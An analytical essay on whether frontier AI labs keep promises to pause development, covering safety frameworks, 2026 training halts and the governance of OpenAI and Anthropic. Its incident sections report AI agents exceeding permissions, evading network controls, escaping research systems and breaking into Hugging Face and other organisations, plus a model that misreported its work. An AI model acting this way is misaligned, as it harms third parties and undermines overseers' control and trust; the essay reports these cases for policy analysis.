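*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 with standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No framework scored above 50% on whether the company clearly commits to halt development when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored 50%, and the other eight, including Google DeepMind, scored 25% or less. The scores reflect what companies wrote, not what they did, and involve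 a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its framework and would probably be lower now.

| Policy | Trigger | Promise | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capabilities outrun the required safeguards | Pause scaling or delay release | An extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated-research threshold, plus either a clear lead or proof that all close rivals are safe | Delay development and release | Losing the lead, or a careless rival close behind |
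| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious project nears AGI first | Stop competing and assist it | OpenAI judges each case |
| OpenAI framework, 2025 | "Critical" capability | Halt further development | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Meta, December 2025 | Safeguards fail on a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Stop development | Another model already makes it possible |
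| xAI, December 2025 | Risks are "material and unjustifiable" | "May" temporarily shut the system down | The company can choose not to |

As Stelling and colleagues point out, clauses about rivals tie a company's precautions to what others do instead of to the danger itself. If every lab has such a clause, one careless company can allow all the others to relax their precautions.

### When a promise might hold

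A promise to pause needs a measurable trigger and a rule for what to do when the measurement is uncertain. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 2, but could not rule out 1.3 or 3. Anthropic would have had to stop under a rule to pause once the best estimate reaches 2, but could have continued under a rule to pause once it is confident that the true figure is above 2. If it stays unclear for months or years whether the threshold has been crossed, a lab's choice between these rules may matter more than where it sets the threshold.

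Someone outside the lab should do the measuring, with access to unreleased models and the right to publish the result. Independent reviewers are hard to find. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to review the company, which would give those nonprofits a reason to go easy on it. Under the July policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals involved cannot have close personal ties to its staff. But Anthropic only has to commission a review when a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

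The lab must also be able to bear the pause. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models is a good example of a small promise. It sets the lab back little, and an evaluator working inside the company could verify it by checking the dates. But 14 days may be too short for anyone to find a serious flaw, so a lab might start there and lengthen the wait as it learns how much a pause sets it back.

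Finally, breaking the promise has to carry a penalty. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The company can also avoid a violation by changing the framework first, as it did in February.

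A lab could set a larger penalty itself. Suppose Dogwood promises to pause for at most three months, which would cost it $2 billion a month, and an outside evaluator has a 70% chance of catching an undeclared crossing. Reporting a crossing would cost Dogwood up to $6 billion, so to deter concealment the penalty has to exceed $6 billion ÷ 0.7, or about $8.6 billion. Dogwood could deposit $9 billion with an independent trustee, who would give the money away if the evaluator found a breach. The arrangement could expire after two years, in case the threshold turned out to be a bad one, but until then Dogwood should need the trustee's consent to change the terms.

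## Pauses that labs have carried out

Labs have stopped work several times without a deposit at stake or a contract requiring it. They have held back finished models, put off training runs and, in one case, halted all training of their most capable models for several days. These cases are better evidence of labs' reluctance to pause than their promises are, though the amount of work that stopped varied greatly.

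### Models that labs kept back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam, fake news and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost very little by waiting nine months, because it had no product to sell and kept developing larger models. GPT-3, announced in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

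Anthropic gave up more in 2022. It trained a first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race between labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and it became the first hugely popular chatbot. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining in *Core Views on AI Safety* that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. So this pause ended because rivals had caught up, not because Anthropic had found Claude to be safer.

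Anthropic had a large business to protect when it announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. It withheld the model from general release because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems. General release followed in June, about four months after Anthropic first had models of this class.

Amodei thought the wait had used up much of Anthropic's lead, but the business kept growing. Anthropic took in about $11.6 billion between April and June, two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025, although Mythos was not on general sale for most of that time. It might have earned more with Mythos on sale, but a lab with other good models can evidently hold back its best one and still do very well.

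The safeguards Anthropic added during the wait were meant to stop customers from misusing the model, which is a different problem from the model's own behavior. By August the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking skills, and most of this activity came from Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

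### OpenAI's summer

OpenAI's first large halt of 2026 came nearly eight weeks after its staff saw the first sign of trouble. Most of these dates come from the company's own account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, although OpenAI had not allowed it to do either.
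- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.
- **5 July.** The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, so OpenAI opened a security incident. It rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations.
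- **8 to 13 July.** The agents set up a new message board, got onto the internet again and broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 to 21 July.** A second alarm led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluations. It connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and told the public the day after that. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

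Staff had at least three chances to stop before the break-in, and each time the work continued or soon restarted. Poor communication was part of the reason, because the leaders who responded on 5 July did not know what the other team had seen in May. Another part was that restarting was the default. Staff treated the agents' behaviour as a fault to repair, and once they had repaired it, nobody had to show that restarting was safe.

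After the break-in, OpenAI paused much more of its work. It locked away the model mainly responsible and shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each type of work separately before letting it resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

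Sales and smaller training runs continued during the pause. OpenAI did not say how much the pause cost, but it said the monitoring it introduced adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. It said it would not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Over a year, a permanent increase in computing of this kind may well slow research more than a two-week pause.

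The Astra decision also tested OpenAI's written promise to halt development of a model at the critical level until it had adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might be at that level. It let some of Astra's training and evaluation continue under its strictest security rules, paused the rest until that work could meet the same rules, and released GPT-6 Astra about a month later. OpenAI could reasonably say it had kept its promise, since it had only preliminary evidence and did add safeguards, though a reader of the framework might still have expected a fuller stop.

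OpenAI has also allowed limited internal use of a model it had withdrawn after safety failures. According to IT Brief New Zealand, it made the first controls deliberately strict, then adjusted them to interrupt staff less often. OpenAI says it has seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards since. That may justify the adjustment, but an uneventful record can also make people less careful, as it did at NASA.

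### OpenAI's September

When an agent reached a public chatbot on 20 September, the automatic cut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI's August rules allowed 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, so if this was one of them, staff took five times as long as the rules allowed.

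OpenAI then widened the halt to its other most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that OpenAI abandoned the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the agent did. Training of the other models restarted on 1 October. OpenAI's count of 11 days, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, starts on the day of the incident, so the wider halt lasted less than 11 days.

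OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Without the pause, it might have trained more capable models on systems with the same flaws. Outsiders cannot be sure that it has found and fixed every flaw. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

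In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman mention the "real competitive cost" of the halt, but OpenAI has not put a figure on it. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is about $1.5 billion over the eleven days of the halt. That is a rough ceiling for the wasted computing, since much of the money went on serving customers, who kept their access to the released models. The lost time probably mattered more. OpenAI has not named the person or body that ordered the halt, and its announcements say only that "we" decided.

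On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about its work and at staying within its authorised scope. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to train later versions from the same base model, so it kept most of the work behind the cancelled release.

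Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November, however, OpenAI listed the decision alongside the training halts as an example of pacing its development. Both descriptions could be true, because a model that lies about its work is both dangerous and a poor product. A company that cared only about its customers might also have held it back.

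### Anthropic's autumn

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. It found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, in one case as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. A fourth case turned up later. In August, Anthropic nevertheless said it did not need to slow down.

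By October, Anthropic had found further unintended actions by Claude on real websites, which it described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This precaution was useful but narrow, because tests could continue offline and the suspension did not stop training or sales.

Anthropic went further, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks as a precaution. The company also held back the general release of some advanced models and the full internal use of one, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Smaller research projects continued. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, staff used the time to move sensitive work onto more secure computers, and Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000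 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new models to sell while it waited.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The writer still believes that the company delayed something, because it disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is a sensible reading, but outsiders still have only Anthropic's word for how long the delay is.

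Amodei does not see the delay as a first step towards a longer stop. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also claimed that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts this for some decisions but not others, and says circumstances sometimes left the company no choice.

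### When biologists stopped

People who discuss AI pauses often cite a group of biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off an experiment that might have put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria, after colleagues objected that such bacteria can live in the human gut.

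In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science and Nature on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. Although no accident had happened, they asked researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

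The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976. The feared harms did not appear, and regulators later relaxed many of the rules.

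These scientists shared some of the reasons that researchers at AI labs have to continue. They were curious, had careers to make, and were competing to publish first. But very little money was at stake. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the first big company built on it, was not founded until 1976. In 2008, Berg wrote in Nature that most of the researchers had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer true by then.

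The moratorium is therefore decent evidence that attachment to the work does not by itself prevent a pause. It is much weaker evidence about whether organisations with shareholders, customers and computing bills would pause. The pause was also coordinated, so nobody who stopped had to watch a rival continue, and it covered only two kinds of experiment in a much larger field.

### Do these pauses refute the charge of reluctance?

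| Halt | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Nine months | Fear of misuse |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release | Most of a year | Fear of speeding up the race |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | General release | About four months | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | A break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
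| OpenAI, September 2026 | All training of the most capable models | Less than 11 days | An agent reached the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | Permanently, for that version | Poor results in safety tests |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two kinds of experiment | About seven months | Possible future harm |

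Labs do sometimes stop. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which thezvi thought gave Anthropic a clear edge. A lab that always put its position in the race first would have been tempted to ship. OpenAI also acted alone, as it had said it would. In the statement reproduced in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, the company wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic then delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals either.

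The longest pauses have been the most limited in scope. Labs have kept models from the public for months while continuing to train them or other models. The only halt to all training of a lab's most capable models lasted less than 11 days. Every lab with products to sell kept selling them during its pause.

OpenAI's two training halts also followed failures that were already public or likely to become so. Continuing could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and new laws, so stopping may have been in the company's interest even if it had no particular concern about AI risk. Car makers recall faulty cars for similar reasons. Alder and Birch, the two invented labs with low and high internal costs of pausing, would probably both have stopped for two weeks after a break-in like this one. Outsiders therefore cannot use pauses of this kind to tell which sort of lab they are dealing with.

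Anthropic's delay fits this pattern less well, since it was a precaution and directly affected the next model. It is the best evidence against the charge so far, but it is recent and unfinished, and it came after a summer of incidents across the industry, including Anthropic's own.

The record is also incomplete, because labs announce the pauses they make but seldom mention the ones they decide against. The public would not know that OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue on 27 June if the agents had not later broken into another company. Nobody outside the labs knows how often staff have let an evaluation continue after a similar alarm and no harm followed, or how often a researcher has asked for a delay and been refused.

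Labs could fill part of this gap by publishing how often staff asked for a halt and what happened next. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose similar reporting, including a count of the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. If labs granted most serious requests, including those that threatened a launch date, the claim that they are reluctant to pause would look much weaker. Schedules would also help, because an evaluator could compare the dates planned before a pause with the actual dates and tell whether the lab lost time or caught up within a few weeks.

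The hard case would be halting all frontier training for months because of a worrying but uncertain test result, rather than an accident, while rivals released better models. No lab has faced that choice in public. Anthropic may come closest in January, because Amodei has said the company will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Continuing the delay after a rival had overtaken Claude would be strong evidence that the company can stop when stopping puts it at a disadvantage. Starting on time would prove little in either direction unless Anthropic had shown an outside evaluator, before January, what it needed to finish first.

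## Boards and trusts meant to put the mission first

Anthropic's directors can overrule its executives if, for example, the executives want to start training a model before the directors think the safety work is finished. A trust whose members own no Anthropic shares chooses most of those directors. OpenAI had tried something similar years earlier by putting its business under the control of a nonprofit board. Both companies wanted to give some power to people who are financially disinterested, meaning they have no shares, options or other income that depends on the company's value. Such people would lose no money from a pause that halved the share price, but they would be imposing it on thousands of employees who might each lose millions of dollars.

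### What a public benefit corporation may do, and what it must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can spend money on safety, but they should be able to explain how shareholders will eventually gain from it. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit specified in the company's charter. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

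A board can therefore order a pause that it expects to make the company permanently less profitable, and can say so openly. Courts will not overturn the decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and struck a balance that a person of sound judgement could approve. But the same test protects a board that decides to continue. Directors who believe the world is safer with their own lab in the lead have also balanced the three interests, and Delaware law does not specify how much weight each one should get.

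The people a lab might harm cannot sue to enforce this duty. Only shareholders can, and together they need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth more than $20 billion, so the listing made it much easier to qualify. Many of Anthropic's employees probably qualify. But a shareholder who thinks the company is too cautious can also sue, and most shareholders have more to gain from the next model than from a pause.

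Under Delaware law since 2020, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when balancing profit against the public benefit. A director with $100 million in shares can generally vote against a pause and keep the law's protection. A company can also give up its public benefit status if its directors and shareholders with a simple majority of the votes agree, unless its charter sets a higher bar. Musk's xAI did so in 2024, but the public learned of it only when CNBC reported it the next year.

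The legal form therefore removes one excuse for not pausing, that shareholders would sue. The directors still decide whether to pause, so it matters who chooses them and whether the staff will comply.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, and only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the business. OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and suggested they think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

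It also capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would keep the rest. The cap was meant to share out an enormous fortune if AGI produced one, and it did little to make a pause easier. An investor whose stake had grown tenfold could still hope for another tenfold gain, so they had as much reason to object to a pause as any ordinary shareholder.

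The board used its power over the company in November 2023:

- **Friday 17 November.** Four of the six directors (Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and so did three senior researchers, including Pachocki.
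- **The weekend.** Investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. The talks failed, and on Sunday night the board hired Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. By the end of the day more than 700 had signed, among them Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
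- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

Staff had several reasons to sign, though nobody can tell from the signatures how much each one mattered. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed him. They also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was now in doubt. Signing was also fairly safe because, according to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees.

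### Legal power and power that lasts

The directors kept their legal power throughout those five days. They could have refused to resign, and no investor had the votes to remove them. But they would have been in charge of a company with hardly any researchers, while its main supplier of computing was hiring its staff. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* attributes Altman's return to Microsoft's power as both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace.

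In their letter, the staff also complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors might have been right if the company's research had ended with it. But Microsoft's offer meant that the same people would continue the same research under a company with no nonprofit above it.

A board that orders a pause could have the same problem. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of a disaster by two percentage points if everyone stayed. If the researchers who do 90% of the work leave and continue it at a rival, the pause might cut the chance by only a fifth of a point. To keep its power, the board needs something that departing researchers can't take with them, such as control of the computing power or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or an agreement with the rivals who would hire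 them.

The November 2023 dismissal is still weak evidence about how staff would respond to a pause, because the board was not trying to order one. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety or the pace of development. A board that published an alarming test result and asked for a three-month pause might get much more support, particularly now that more than a thousand lab employees have signed the petition on pacing. But a long pause would probably reduce the value of employees' shares, which the dismissal only threatened.

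The directors were also weakened by their dependence on the chief executive for information. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Altman owned no shares in OpenAI at the time, so removing a leader's financial stake did not by itself make the board's job easy.

### What the attorneys general required

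In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this structure. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and its investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, Microsoft had about 27%, and staff and other investors had the rest.

OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where it has its legal seat, and California, where it has its headquarters. Attorneys general oversee charities, and either of them could have gone to court to stop the change. They did not object, but they obtained several conditions:

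- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' returns.
- The foundation keeps a safety committee that can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of that committee, must have no seat on the company's board.
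- OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's rule on safety goes further than ordinary public benefit law. A director who voted against a safety pause because it would hurt the share price would be breaking the company's own rules. Only shareholders can enforce an ordinary public benefit corporation's purpose, but OpenAI also has to answer to two public officials.

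In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained under the new arrangement than the board was in 2023. Fried mainly worries about investors, because the people who control the company may decide to sacrifice it. Fried thinks the present directors will probably do nothing drastic because Altman chose them, but their successors might. Fried also expects that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its terms made a share offering difficult.

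The same facts would also worry someone who wants OpenAI to be able to pause, because directors are less likely to stop Altman if he chose them. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when the foundation reviews a decision to continue, most of its directors will have helped make it.

The foundation itself also has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A pause that halved the company's value would have cost the foundation about $65 billion that it could otherwise have given away. Its directors would not lose their own money, but they might feel that loss much as the Anthropic founders who have pledged most of their shares to charity would. The restructuring also did nothing to keep staff from leaving,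 which was how the previous board lost.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set up their company as a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary matters but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and receive pay only for their time, according to Anthropic. They choose their own successors after consulting the company. In late 2026 the trust had four members, with a fifth place empty. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists them:

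- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and joined the trust in July 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October.

None of them has made a career in AI safety. One of the original five trustees, Paul Christiano, was a well-known alignment researcher, but he left in 2024. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may not matter much if the trustees choose directors who understand the risks, and Bernanke has more experience than most people with making unpopular decisions in a crisis. But trustees who can't judge a test result themselves have to rely on someone who can, and most people who know Anthropic's models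 are employees of the company.

Trustees can also take jobs at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to join Anthropic. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has something to lose by opposing its leaders, even without owning shares. Anthropic could address this by making former trustees wait two or three years before working there.

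The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026). So for almost three years after Anthropic created the trust, its appointees could not have carried a board vote on their own.

The directors the trust appoints may have a financial stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and one of the trust's appointees, has stock units for 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he set up also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. The $780,000 is unlikely to matter to a billionaire. Still, the vote on a pause belongs to directors who may have a stake, rather than to the trustees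 who have none.

The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", as quoted in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The board can, so the trustees would have to act through the directors, replacing any who refused. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor whom Anthropic consulted on the design, thought that something like OpenAI's crisis could happen at Anthropic too.

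### Who can overrule the trust?

From the beginning, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained more seats.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this rule. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), pointed out that the trust exists to act against people with enormous incentives and could easily have no practical power. Outsiders could not check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. He later looked into the voting threshold and tentatively judged it reasonable, but still wanted the agreement published. But Fried told Gioino that this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid going too far.

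They broadly agree that if the rule makes trustees back down whenever investors strongly object, investors are safer, but a pause that investors strongly oppose is unlikely. Such a rule reassures investors largely because it weakens the trustees when a pause would cost the most.

Before the listing, Anthropic gave its founders a much larger role. The first draft of its S-1 had no special founder share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In a later draft, Anthropic added the Class F share, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC and gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If Anthropic issues more ordinary shares, the Class F share's voting weight adjusts to keep it at 50.1%.

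The seven founders each have one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them can usually decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions need a larger majority. The founders together own about 10% of Anthropic (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026), so four of them, with about 6% of the company, can direct more than half the votes. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through personal shares, so all seven cast roughly 61% when they agree.

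If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the ordinary Class A shares, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the other shareholders. If 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, for example, the Class F share also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

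Employees get their limited votes from Class E shares, which carry no right to profits. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, these votes let employees and founders together overrule the trust. Strategic partners such as Google mainly hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes.

| Matter | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Electing or removing four of the seven directors | The trust |
| Electing the other three directors, and general shareholder votes | Founder LLC, if most founders agree |
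| The same matters when the founders are deadlocked | Class A shareholders |
| Overruling the trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| The other three seats and general votes after the Class F share ends | Class A shareholders |

The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it begins to expire if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back without payment after another 450 days, or about 18 months in total. The trust keeps its four seats afterwards. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will also divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly.

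### A dispute over a pause

Suppose Anthropic's safety tests give a worrying but uncertain result in January. The four directors the trust elected want to extend the delay by six months. All seven founders and the three directors they helped elect want to start training.

1. The board votes four to three for the extension. An ordinary majority is normally enough, so the pause goes ahead. Gioino notes that some board decisions need a supermajority, and if this were one of them, four votes might not be enough.
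2. The founders take the matter to a shareholder vote and win with about 61%. The pause continues anyway. Under Delaware law the directors manage the company, so a shareholder resolution telling them to resume is normally only advice. The founders could replace the three directors who already agree with them, which would change nothing.
3. The founders persuade one of the other four directors, and the board votes four to three to resume. The trust can remove that director and elect someone who favours the pause. It would win in the end, but the lab might have been training for weeks by then.
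4. The founders ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. If Mowshowitz is right about the S-1, they can win, and the pause ends. Many of the employees would be voting on the value of their own shares.
5. The founders and most of the researchers threaten to leave. Nothing in the charter can make them stay, and the directors are in the position of OpenAI's board in November 2023.

But Anthropic's founders would have more to lose from a walkout than Altman did. A founder who quits can lose membership of Founder LLC, according to The Straits Times. If only two of the seven remained and nobody succeeded the others, the Class F share would begin to expire. The founders would also be leaving a company whose rivals might by then face the same safety rules. Ordinary researchers could leave more easily because they have no such votes to lose.

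Suppose the founders want the six-month pause and outside shareholders want to resume. The shareholders could do little to stop the pause. They can't outvote a united Founder LLC, they have no say over the trust's four seats, and a court would probably accept a pause as a reasonable balance of interests. Amodei and the other executives could begin the pause themselves, as they did with the present delay, and the board would have to step in to stop them.

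Anthropic's structure is therefore much better at protecting a pause the founders want than at forcing one on them. Whether this is enough depends on how far one trusts the seven founders, who have spent years building Claude. The experiments on biased judgement suggest they are likely to lean towards continuing, even though they have pledged most of their money to charity.

Other founders have more personal control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026 with power concentrated in Musk, according to The Straits Times. Zuckerberg or Musk could order a pause immediately, and outside shareholders could do little except sell their shares or sue. But neither company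 has a trust like Anthropic's, which could choose a majority of directors against the founder's wishes. In October 2026 Meta moved to strengthen its founder's control by announcing a dividend of non-voting shares, and a shareholder challenged it in a Delaware court within a week, Legal 500 reports.

### When guardians defy the owners

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They count only one case before OpenAI and Anthropic, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission and whose members Unilever could not easily remove.

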